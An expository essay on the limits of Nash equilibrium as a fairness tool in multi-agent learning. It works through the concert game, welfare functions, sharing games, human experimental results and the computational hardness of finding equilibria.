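# Why the Nash Equilibrium Is Hard to Use for Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning

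## What would it mean to make agents fair by means of an equilibrium?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs learn to act in a shared environment (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, MIT Press, 2024). They may divide bandwidth among customers, bargain on people's behalf or fetch goods in a warehouse. What one program does changes what the others can earn, so someone eventually has to ask who gets how much and whether the division is fair.

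Game theory, the mathematical study of such interactions, has had a standard account of how self-interested parties behave since John Nash's work of 1950. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing course alone. This idea may appeal to a designer who cares about fairness, because if a fair arrangement is also an equilibrium, no agent has a reason to break it and nobody has to police it. However, it can be hard to find an arrangement that is both fair and an equilibrium.

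### Agents, games and equilibria

An agent is anything that acts on its own in an environment to meet an objective. In their survey *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) count software, robots and people as agents. Each agent has a set of actions to choose from. In the simplest kind of game, all agents choose once, at the same moment, and the combination of their choices (the joint action) determines a numerical payoff for each of them. Each agent's objective is to make its own payoff large.

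A strategy is a rule for choosing an action. A pure strategy always picks the same action. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and the agent draws one at random using those probabilities. Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, describes a player who does this on every occasion, always with the same probabilities. Each agent draws independently of the others, which will matter below.

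A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, write sᵢ for the strategy of agent i, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of all the others, and uᵢ for agent i's expected payoff. The strategies marked with a star form a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*)

for every agent i and every alternative strategy sᵢ. Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that mixed strategies count. His theorem puts no limit on how many there are, and it gives no assurance that the agents do equally well in any of them.

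The definition of a Nash equilibrium considers only changes that one agent makes alone, so everyone might still gain if several agents changed their strategies together. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. An equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal, or vice versa. Pareto-optimal outcomes can also be unfair. For example, giving everything to one agent is Pareto-optimal if that agent would lose by sharing.

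A learning agent starts without knowing the payoffs and adjusts its behaviour from the rewards it receives. De Jong and colleagues describe a simple case, the learning automaton. It keeps a probability for each of its actions, tries one, receives a numerical reward, and uses that reward to update the probability of trying the same action again. When several automata learn side by side, each one's reward depends on what all of them did, but no automaton observes the actions of the others. Each automaton observes only that the same action brings a high reward at some times and a low one at others.

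Most tasks of interest also take more than one step. The usual model is the Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state, every agent chooses an action, and the joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A strategy in a Markov game is usually called a policy, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent's payoff becomes its expected return,

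V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are its rewards step by step and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, discounts later rewards. The one-shot game is the special case with a single state and a single step.

### The concert game

A small example shows most of the problems. Two agents want to spend the evening together, but agent 1 prefers Bach and agent 2 prefers Stravinsky. They cannot talk before choosing. Each cell below gives agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

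| | Agent 2 goes to Bach | Agent 2 goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes to Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to go to the Bach concert. Agent 2 would prefer that they both go to Stravinsky, but if it went there alone, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. By the same reasoning, it is also an equilibrium for both to go to Stravinsky. The two outcomes in which the agents go to different concerts are not equilibria, because either agent could gain by joining the other.

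There is one more equilibrium, in mixed strategies. An agent will randomise between two actions only if both have the same expected payoff; otherwise it would do better to drop the worse one. If agent 1 goes to Bach with probability p, agent 2 expects 2p from Bach and 3(1 − p) from Stravinsky, which are equal when p = 3/5. If agent 2 goes to Bach with probability q, agent 1 expects 3q from Bach and 2(1 − q) from Stravinsky, which are equal when q = 2/5. Each agent therefore picks its own favourite with probability 3/5.

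At these probabilities, each agent's expected payoff is 2 × 3/5 = 1.2. They meet at Bach with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and at Stravinsky with the same probability. The payoff is low because they miss each other with the remaining probability of 13/25, and then both get nothing. There are no other equilibria. If q is above 2/5, agent 1's only best reply is to always go to Bach, and agent 2 must then do the same. If q is below 2/5, both end up at Stravinsky.

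In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) analyzes the same game with payoffs of 2 and 1 instead of 3 and 2. The paper's practical lesson is that an engineer who reports that an algorithm "converged to a Nash equilibrium" has not yet said how well it did, because an agent in that version might be earning 2 or 0.67.

Repeating the game adds more equilibria to choose from. Suppose the two agents play every week, the state tells them whether the week is odd or even, and γ is 0.9. Going to Bach every week is an equilibrium, with returns of 30 and 20. Alternating, beginning with Bach, is also an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain in any week by going elsewhere alone. It yields nearly equal returns of about 25.3 and 24.7. The Markov game therefore has a much fairer equilibrium than the single-evening game, but the lopsided equilibria remain, and the definition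 of equilibrium provides no basis for choosing between them and the fairer one.

### Formulas for fairness

If all agents had the same payoff function, the goal would be clear. When their payoffs differ, there are several candidates, and the lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* list Nash equilibrium, Pareto-optimality, and social welfare and fairness as separate answers to what a game's solution should be. Equilibrium describes agents' incentives, so a designer needs another measure to judge whether an outcome is fair. The usual one is a welfare function, which turns all agents' payoffs u₁, …, uₙ into one number to maximise.

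- The plain sum, or utilitarian welfare, is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. It takes no account of who gets what.
- Egalitarian welfare is min(u₁, …, uₙ), the payoff of the worst-off agent.
- Nash welfare is the product u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. Maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, ln u₁ + … + ln uₙ, so doubling one agent's payoff counts for as much as doubling any other's. It requires positive payoffs. Despite the name, it is not the same thing as a Nash equilibrium.
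- α-fairness is U(u₁) + … + U(uₙ), where U(x) = x¹⁻ᵅ/(1 − α), or ln x when α = 1.
- Generalised Gini welfare is w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, where u₍₁₎ is the lowest payoff, u₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, and the positive weights fall from w₁ to wₙ and add up to 1.

The α-fairness family comes from research on computer networks, where engineers used it to share out bandwidth. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the expected returns of learning agents. When the parameter α is 0, the formula is the plain sum of the returns. At α = 1 it is the logarithmic form of Nash welfare, and as α grows without limit, only the worst-off agent counts.

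These formulas can disagree sharply, for example when the possible payoffs to two agents are (1, 10), (2, 7) and (3, 4). The plain sum is highest for (1, 10), at 11. Nash welfare is highest for (2, 7), whose product is 14 against 10 and 12. Egalitarian welfare is highest for (3, 4). Raising α from 0 to 1 to 2 selects the same three divisions in the same order. Generalised Gini welfare depends on the weights. With 2/3 on the lower payoff and 1/3 on the higher, it selects (1, 10), and with 4/5 and 1/5 it selects (3, 4). The mathematics doesn't determine which division is fair, so a designer has to choose one and defend the choice.

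*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) lists three minimal requirements for a fairness measure. Efficiency means the score should rise when one agent gains and none loses. Impartiality means the score should stay the same when the agents' names are swapped. Equity, in the form economists call the Pigou-Dalton principle, means the score should rise when a better-off agent gives part of its advantage to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

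The plain sum fails the equity test, since going from (1, 4) to (2, 3) leaves it at 5. Egalitarian welfare fails the efficiency test, because it gives (2, 3) and (2, 10) the same score. Generalised Gini welfare meets all three demands, which helps explain why it is used so often in work on fair learning. Nash welfare also meets them as long as payoffs are positive.

Applied to the concert game, the sum, the minimum and the product give these scores:

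| Equilibrium | Expected payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at Bach | 3, 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Both at Stravinsky | 2, 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Mixed | 1.2, 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.44 |

No equilibrium is both equal and efficient. Each pure equilibrium is Pareto-optimal but favours one agent. The mixed equilibrium treats the agents alike but comes last on every measure in the table, including the payoff of the worst-off agent. Even the agent disappointed by the Bach concert gets 2, while each agent averages only 1.2 under the mixed equilibrium. Its equality also holds only on average, since whenever the two agents meet, one gets 3 and the other 2. No impartial measure can help choose between the pure equilibria, because they are mirror images and must score the same.

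People in this position would toss a coin and go together to whichever concert came up. Each would then expect 2.5, for a sum of 5, a minimum of 2.5 and a product of 6.25, which is at least as good as the best equilibrium in every column. But independent strategies cannot depend on a shared coin. If each agent randomises privately, the highest equal payoff they can expect is 1.25 each, when both go to either concert with probability 1/2. Even that is not an equilibrium, since agent 1 could raise its expected payoff to 1.5 by always going to Bach. The coin toss belongs to a broader class of solutions, the correlated equilibria, in which agents act on a common random signal.

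### Three ways to use an equilibrium

"Using a Nash equilibrium for fairness" can refer to at least three different projects, and an objection to one does not always apply to the others.

A designer can compute an equilibrium and prescribe it to the agents. To do so, the designer must know all the actions, all the payoffs and, in a Markov game, how the state changes. Garrido-Merchán calls this the planning problem, as distinct from the learning problem, in which the agents have only samples of experience. The prescription is stable because an agent gains nothing by disobeying if it expects the rest to obey. In the concert game, however, the designer must still pick one concert, and the theory gives no grounds for the choice, so any fairness in the result comes from the criterion the designer adds.

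Or the designer may let selfish learners run and accept wherever they settle. Here the equilibrium is either a forecast of where learning ends or the point the algorithm is supposed to reach. Garrido-Merchán thinks these two roles cause much of the confusion in the field. Game theorists use an equilibrium as a consistency condition and don't claim that anyone will reach it, whereas reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat it as a target. Garrido-Merchán considers it badly suited to that use.

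The concert game illustrates how arbitrary the learned equilibrium can be. If two gradual learners start near the mixed equilibrium and agent 2 by chance goes to Bach slightly more than 2/5 of the time, Bach has a higher expected payoff for agent 1 than Stravinsky. Agent 1 then goes to Bach more often, which makes it the better choice for agent 2 as well, and the pair moves towards going to Bach every night. With the opposite luck, they would have ended at Stravinsky. Either way, an accident of early training leaves one agent permanently worse off than the other.

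The remaining approach is to build fairness into each agent's utility, the quantity the agent maximises, and look for an equilibrium of the changed game. De Jong and colleagues did this with inequity aversion, a model of people's dislike of unequal outcomes. Their system converts each agent's payoff into a utility that falls as inequality grows, and the learning rule uses that utility instead of the raw payoff. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses Nash welfare instead. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus λ times the sum of the logarithms of everyone else's payoffs, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 (written α in the paper, but not the α of α-fairness).

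They tried the idea on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each cooperate or defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the lone cooperator gets 1. Selfish agents defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other does. With the fairness term added, cooperating with a cooperator is worth (1 + λ) ln 3, and defecting against one is worth ln 4 + λ ln 1, which equals ln 4. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once λ reaches ln(4/3)/ln 3, or about 0.26, so the agents need only a modest regard for each other.

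That is a real success for the method, but a limited one, because with these payoffs mutual defection is still an equilibrium for every λ below 1. Mutual defection is worth (1 + λ) ln 2 to each agent in the changed game. An agent that switches to cooperation alone gets ln 1 + λ ln 4, or 2λ ln 2, which is smaller whenever λ is below 1. The fairness term has made a good equilibrium possible without removing the bad one, and the agents may settle in either.

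Giving all agents the same fair objective does not solve the problem. The paper on α-fairness takes this approach and proves that its learning procedure never lowers the shared objective from one round to the next and converges towards Nash equilibria. At such an equilibrium, no agent can raise the shared objective alone, but several agents changing together still might. In the concert game, giving both agents any of the welfare functions above means both pure equilibria remain, because an agent that changes its choice alone still reduces both payoffs to zero.

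All three projects face the same difficulties, in different proportions. An equilibrium may be unfair, as in the concert game, and a game may have no equilibrium that anyone would call fair.

An equilibrium may also be too hard to compute. The case of two agents and two concerts takes only a few lines of algebra, but finding a Nash equilibrium in general is PPAD-hard, which is strong evidence that no fast method exists for all games. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that a fair one does.

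Finally, an equilibrium may change abruptly. In the concert game, agent 1's best reply switches from always Stravinsky to always Bach as agent 2's probability of choosing Bach passes 2/5, and agent 1 is indifferent only at exactly 2/5. Learning algorithms mostly work by making small adjustments, and they rely on these having small effects. Some models of human fairness also break that assumption. When de Jong and colleagues had agents divide a sum of money, the proposer's utility rose with the share it kept, up to the largest share the other side would tolerate, and dropped to zero just beyond it.

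## Does an equilibrium pick out a fair outcome?

The concert game has two lopsided equilibria and one that gives both agents the same low payoff, but changing the payoffs would not fix the underlying problem. The inequalities that define a Nash equilibrium compare an agent's payoff only with what the same agent would get by acting differently, not with another agent's payoff. Multiplying all of agent 1's payoffs by a thousand would make an evening at Bach pay 3,000 and 2, but it would leave every equilibrium unchanged.

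The definition of an equilibrium also leaves out the harm that one agent does to another. Garrido-Merchán gives a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator gets 0. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent always gets more by defecting, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Its total payoff is 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is better by both the plain sum and egalitarian welfare, and mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. Of the criteria that Garrido-Merchán compares, only the security value agrees with the equilibrium. The security value is the payoff that an agent can guarantee itself against the most hostile opponent, and here it is 1. A designer who asks for an equilibrium in this game therefore chooses mutual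 defection over mutual cooperation, perhaps without noticing.

Now suppose that agent 1 loses a further 100 whenever agent 2 defects. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −100 for cooperating and −99 for defecting. Agent 1 still does better by defecting either way, because its own action does not change the extra loss. Agent 2's payoffs are the same as before, so it also still does better by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore still the only equilibrium, now with payoffs of −99 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. The same reasoning holds however large the extra loss is, so there is no limit to how low one agent's equilibrium payoff can be.

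### Four games about sharing

Economists often study fairness with four small games. Their equilibria take only a few lines to work out, so any problem with the results comes from the equilibrium concept rather than the difficulty of computing it.

In the ultimatum game, one agent (the proposer) offers the other (the responder) part of a sum of money, say 10 dollars. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If it rejects, neither gets anything. The usual prediction comes from reasoning backwards. A responder that cares only about money accepts any positive offer, since the alternative is nothing. The proposer can foresee this, so it offers the smallest positive amount. If offers must be in whole dollars, the proposer keeps 9 and the responder gets 1.

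*Human-inspired computational fairness* (De Jong and Tuyls, 2010) calls this the Nash equilibrium of the game, but it is only one of many. Suppose the responder's strategy is to accept 5 dollars or more and reject anything less. The proposer's best reply is to offer 5, and the responder cannot gain by changing its rule against that offer. The even split is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. The same argument with a different threshold supports every other division, including one that gives the responder everything.

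Nash's condition allows every division of the money. The standard way to narrow these down is a stricter requirement called subgame perfection, which leads to the 9–1 split, one of the most unequal. It requires a strategy to be a best reply even at points the game never reaches. A responder that rejected 4 dollars would get nothing instead of 4 dollars, so a threat to reject that offer fails the requirement. *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) describes making and accepting low offers as the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

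In the Nash bargaining game, all agents simultaneously claim part of a common sum. If the claims add up to more than the sum, everyone gets nothing; otherwise each agent gets what it claimed. With two agents and 100 dollars, any pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, because an agent that claims more gets nothing and an agent that claims less gets less. So 50–50 is an equilibrium, and so is 99–1. De Jong and colleagues point out another equilibrium, in which all agents claim the whole sum. With two agents, both then get nothing, but neither can gain by claiming less, because the other's claim already uses up all the money.

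An equilibrium can also give everyone the same payoff and still be bad for everyone. Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* describes a game in which an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two passengers. The manager does not know what the antiques cost, so he asks each passenger to write down a price between 2 and 100 dollars without consulting the other. The airline pays both passengers the lower price, plus 2 dollars for the one who named it and minus 2 dollars for the other. If they name the same price, both get that price.

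Two passengers who both claim 100 dollars get 100 each, but either could get 101 by claiming 99 instead. Against 99, the best reply is 98, which pays 100, and against 98 it is 97. The undercutting stops only at 2, where a passenger who claims more gets nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2 dollars.

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. Each of n players has an amount C and puts some part of it, cᵢ, into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by a factor r, which is greater than 1 but less than n, and divides the result equally. Player i ends up with

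C − cᵢ + (r/n)(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

With four players, 10 dollars each and r = 2, a player who contributes a dollar gets back 50 cents, and the other three players get 50 cents each. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Everyone leaves with 10 dollars if nobody contributes, and with 20 if everyone contributes everything. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider leaves with 25 dollars and the others with 15 each.

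In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, the equilibrium gives every player the same payoff. A designer who checked only for equality would accept both results. But the players could have received 100 dollars each in the first game and 20 dollars each in the second, and every welfare function introduced so far ranks those outcomes higher.

### How people play

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The rejections are harder to reconcile with equilibrium than the offers are. An even split can be a Nash equilibrium outcome, but in no Nash equilibrium does a responder reject a positive offer that the proposer actually makes, because the responder would gain by accepting it. In the first ultimatum experiment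 (Güth and colleagues, 1982), one responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4. A common explanation is that people would rather lose some money than accept unfair treatment, as models of inequity aversion assume.

Half of the results came from games over 10 dollars or less, so people may have rejected low offers out of pride because they had little money to lose. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejections became rarer as the sums grew, but that the stakes made little difference to offers. Going from the smallest sum in their data to the largest, which was 17.6% of the country's annual output per head, lowered the share offered by less than 6 percentage points. Proposers also offered somewhat less once they had played before, which is a small step towards the selfish prediction.

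Most of those experiments used students, often of economics or business. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. There, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for a stake of at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% in Lamalera, an island village. The smallest possible offer was not common in any of the societies.

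Responders varied even more. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer, although more than three quarters of their offers were below 30%. Hadza foragers in Tanzania rejected 9 of the 21 offers that gave them a fifth of the money or less. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders rejected offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half. Henrich and colleagues judge that self-interest accurately predicts responders' behaviour in about half of the societies, so it predicts responders better than proposers. Some of these accurate predictions are uninformative, though. The Aché of Paraguay rejected no offers, but they received hardly any low ones.

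A selfish proposer who expects people to reject low offers should make a decent one, so an offer of 40% doesn't necessarily show that the proposer cares about fairness. Henrich and colleagues report that students' offers come fairly close to what would earn them the most money, given how often responders reject. In the dictator game, where the responder can't refuse, students most often give nothing, and their average gift is usually between 20% and 30%. Fear of rejection therefore explains only part of their generosity. It seems to explain less in the small-scale societies. In every group where the researchers could estimate the most profitable offer, the average offer was higher than that estimate, although the estimate assumes that proposers don't mind risk.

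In the public goods game, the same research team found contributions well above zero everywhere:

| Group | Average share contributed | Players who contributed nothing | Players who contributed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 22% | 38% | 0% |
| Mapuche (Chile) | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| University of Michigan students | 43% | 33% | 26% |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 54% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Huinca (non-Mapuche Chileans) | 58% | 0% | 17% |
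| Orma (herders) | 58% | 0% | 25% |
| Aché | 65% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The comparison is rough. Only 12 Mapuche and 12 Huinca took part, and the Michigan students and Machiguenga played a version in which they withdrew money from a pool instead of paying into it. Still, these two groups played by identical rules, and the students left about twice as much in the pool. Groups that average near 50% can also differ widely in how individuals contribute. Of the Michigan students, 59% contributed either everything or nothing, while only 6.5% of the Tsimane did. Few or no Mapuche and Aché players chose either extreme.

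De Jong and colleagues write that people playing the traveller's dilemma consistently claim close to the maximum, for example 98 dollars, and earn 90 or more, where perfectly rational players would get 2. Ignorance of game theory doesn't seem to be the reason. In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) asked members of the Game Theory Society for their strategy in a one-shot version and their belief about what the others would do. Very few played the equilibrium or expected their opponents to. A fifth chose the cooperative claim, even though another strategy earns more against every possible opponent.

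People do not always make high claims, however. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025), a guide for classroom experiments, cites 1999 work by Capra and colleagues in which people played far from the equilibrium when the penalty for the higher claim was low and converged to it when the penalty was high. The equilibrium is the same in both cases. The penalty matters because it changes how much a passenger loses by guessing wrong. If the other passenger claims 99 and the penalty is 2 dollars, claiming 100 pays 97 and claiming 98 pays 100, a difference of 3 dollars. With a penalty of 50 dollars, the same two claims pay 49 and 148, a difference of 99 dollars. A passenger who hopes for cooperation therefore risks very little when the penalty is low and far more when it is high, but the Nash condition depends only on whether a gain exists, not on its size.

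Santos and colleagues found a similar gap in a version of the ultimatum game with several responders. They recruited people online, put them in groups of 5 or 10, and asked them to choose an offer to make and the minimum offer they would accept. In some groups, a proposal passed if at least one responder accepted it, while in others all responders had to accept. People offered more when the group needed unanimity. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, proposers offer the minimum possible under either rule.

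The Nash bargaining game is the exception, because people usually settle on an even split, which is an equilibrium. But the equilibrium condition does not explain why they choose that split, since 99–1 is also an equilibrium. To arrive at 50–50, players need some shared idea of a reasonable division.

Designers often need to know how an agent will do against people. An agent that plays the selfish equilibrium of the ultimatum game tries to keep almost everything, and gets nothing if its human partner rejects the offer. De Jong and Tuyls compare this with a business whose customers leave because they find the service unfair. They add that offering half is safe but probably too generous for an agent meant to maximise its income, since many people would accept 30%. The best offer depends on the lowest share the other player will accept. The agent may not know this threshold, and evidence from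 small-scale societies suggests that it differs a great deal from place to place. Henrich and colleagues could explain much of that variation by how far a society relied on markets and how much its members gained from working together. A designer who wants an agent to copy human fairness would therefore have to decide which people it should copy.

### Why stability still matters

If an agent can gain by breaking a fair arrangement, the arrangement may not last. In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation raises its payoff from 3 to 5. Mutual cooperation is an approximate equilibrium only if the agents are willing to pass up a gain of 2.

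Human play supports this worry. Players of the public goods game begin fairly cooperatively, but when the same people play it repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero. According to de Jong and Tuyls, players cut their contributions after noticing that those who contributed less earned more. The equilibrium, which predicts play poorly in the first round, predicts it much better by the last.

Software agents may be less forgiving than people. De Jong and Tuyls stress that many multi-agent systems are open, meaning that agents built by somebody else can join, and some of these may be looking for others to exploit. They can take more from an agent whose fixed rule is fairer. Suppose that fair agents in the four-player game always contribute their 10 dollars. Against one free rider, they earn 15 each, still more than the 10 they would have if nobody contributed. Against two free riders, they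 earn 10 each, so they gain nothing by cooperating. A single fair agent among three free riders earns 5, while each free rider earns 15.

One remedy is to change the incentives so that agents earn more by acting fairly. People keep contributions high when they can punish each other by paying a small amount to impose a larger loss. Suppose each of the three contributors pays 1 dollar to take 2 dollars from the free rider. The free rider's 25 dollars become 19, less than the 20 it would have earned by contributing, so contributing is now the better choice. But each punisher ends up with 14 dollars instead of 15. A selfish agent would therefore leave the punishing to others, and if all of them do this, nobody punishes and free riding is again the better choice. De Jong and Tuyls call this a second-order dilemma. Repeating the game can also make a fair outcome an equilibrium, if agents base their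 behaviour on what the others did before.

Santos and colleagues studied another way of protecting fairness, using a mathematical model of a population whose members tend to imitate whoever is doing well. They added a few agents that always offer a high share and refuse a low one. Fair behaviour then became more stable across the population, even where a proposal needed few acceptances to pass. The result applies to simulated imitators, not to people or reinforcement learners, but it suggests that a designer may not need to control every agent to make a fair arrangement last.

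How much stability matters depends on who controls the agents. A company that owns all the robots in a warehouse can program them to share the work, and no separate owner would profit from reprogramming one of them. Stability could still be a problem during training if each robot learned from its own reward, but the company sets the rewards and can change them. When bidding or bargaining agents belong to rival firms, the designer can't control their programs or rewards, so an arrangement that one firm could profit by breaking probably won't last, even if it looks fair.

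Stability narrows the possible outcomes but doesn't pick out a fair one. In the Nash bargaining game, claims of 40 and 40 out of 100 are not an equilibrium, since either agent could ask for more, but a 99–1 split is an equilibrium, as is an even split.

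## How hard is it to compute an equilibrium, and a fair one in particular?

If a game has many equilibria and only some are fair, a designer could look for the fairest one and prescribe it to the agents. Finding it in games larger than the examples so far requires an algorithm, and many kinds of games have no known fast one.

### The size of a game

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint actions. Each agent has a payoff for every joint action, so the full payoff table holds nearly 98 million numbers. With twenty agents, the number of joint actions rises to about 95 trillion. A Markov game needs such a table for every state.

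Even one agent can have too many actions to list. In a Colonel Blotto game, a standard model of competition over resources, each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields. In the classic version, a player wins each battlefield where it places more soldiers than its opponent. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) gives the formula for the number of possible divisions, which is about 4.3 trillion for 100 soldiers and 10 battlefields.

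Many large games have much shorter descriptions. Suppose the ten agents stand in a ring, and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its two neighbours. Then describing one agent's payoffs takes 5³, or 125, numbers, and describing the whole game takes 1,250. Other games can be described by a short program that computes any payoff.

Computer scientists therefore measure an algorithm's speed against the length of the game's description. They call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that compact descriptions prevent a problem from seeming hard only because its payoff table is enormous.

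An equilibrium can be hard to compute even in a small game. A game between two agents with 50 actions each has only 5,000 payoffs, but no known method is fast on every game of that kind.

### Finding any equilibrium

We found the mixed equilibrium of the concert game by assuming that each agent used both actions and solving for the probabilities that made both actions equally good for each agent. The same method works for any game with two agents if we guess correctly which actions each agent uses. A computer can check a single guess quickly, but the number of possible guesses grows exponentially with the number of actions, because an agent with n actions can use any of 2ⁿ − 1 sets of them. The concert game has 9 combinations to try, while a game between two agents with 50 actions each has more than 10³⁰.

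The Lemke-Howson algorithm, a classic alternative, follows a path of candidates to an equilibrium. It is often quick, but Savani and von Stengel constructed games in which the path is exponentially long.

A path of this kind also defines the class PPAD. The path runs through a network of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. It starts at a point that has an arrow out but none in, and follows the arrows. It can never return to an earlier point, because that point would need another arrow leading into it, so in a finite network the path must end. However, the network may have 2¹⁰⁰ points, and someone following the path has only a rule that gives the arrows at the current point. At a billion steps per second, visiting all the points would take about 40 trillion years. A problem belongs to PPAD if a fast procedure can turn it into a search for the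 end of such a path.

In 2002, it was still an open question how hard it is to find an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou then proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for three or more players, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two. The proofs translate any network of paths, with one end given, into a game whose equilibria reveal another end. A fast algorithm for equilibria would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and decades of work on those problems have not produced one. The results also hold for approximate equilibria if the permitted gain from switching strategies shrinks as the game grows, for example to 1/n of the payoff range in a two-player game with n actions each.

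The major exception is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If each player chooses a strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, the two strategies form an equilibrium. Linear programming, a method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds these strategies in polynomial time.

Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, so a designer cannot make the outcome fairer by choosing a different equilibrium. The method for finding equilibria in these games also does not extend to three players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The original players' equilibria do not change, so finding one is just as hard as in the original game.

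The Colonel Blotto game shows how narrow the exception for constant-sum games is. Fast algorithms exist for finding an equilibrium in the classic two-player version, despite its huge number of actions. But Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove that even approximate equilibria are PPAD-hard to find when the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, even with two battlefields.

They also found that when there are more players and each values the battlefields differently, the rule for ties can determine how hard it is to find an equilibrium. If everyone who ties for the most soldiers on a battlefield receives its full value, a fast algorithm finds an exact equilibrium. If those players split the value equally, which is the more natural rule, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with only five players.

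### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

A designer may not mind if an agent could gain a little by changing its strategy. Payoffs are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.1 means each agent could gain at most a tenth of the payoff range.

Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou devised a simple method for two agents that achieves a tolerance of 0.5. It starts with any strategy for agent 1, finds agent 2's best reply to it, and then finds agent 1's best reply to that. Agent 1 plays its original strategy half the time and its best reply the other half, while agent 2 always plays its reply. Neither agent can gain more than half the payoff range by switching strategies, because agent 1 is already playing a best reply half the time, and agent 2 is playing a best reply to the strategy agent 1 uses the other half.

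In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, the method can turn an equal equilibrium into an unequal approximation. If agent 1 starts by cooperating, agent 2's best reply is to defect, and agent 1's best reply to that is also to defect. The method therefore has agent 1 cooperate half the time while agent 2 always defects. Agent 1's expected payoff is 0.5 and agent 2's is 3, whereas both get 1 in the exact equilibrium. The approximation still counts as fairly accurate, because the usual measure considers only how much an agent could gain by switching strategy, not the gap between agents. Agent 1 could gain only 0.5, a tenth of the payoff range, by always defecting.

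The best guaranteed tolerance for two-player games fell to 0.3393 by 2008 and took fifteen more years to reach 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm with a tolerance of about 0.30954 + δ, where δ can be any positive number, though smaller values take longer. The guarantee holds for every two-player game and needs no unproven assumption. The paper is a recent preprint, and OpenAI's Codex largely produced the proof, but Li and Li supply programs that check it.

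A gain of 31% of the payoff range is still large. In the concert game, it is about 0.93. Suppose agent 1 always goes to Bach and agent 2 joins it only 54% of the time. Agent 2 expects a payoff of 1.08 but could get 2 by always going. That gain of 0.92 is below 0.93, so this wasteful arrangement passes the test.

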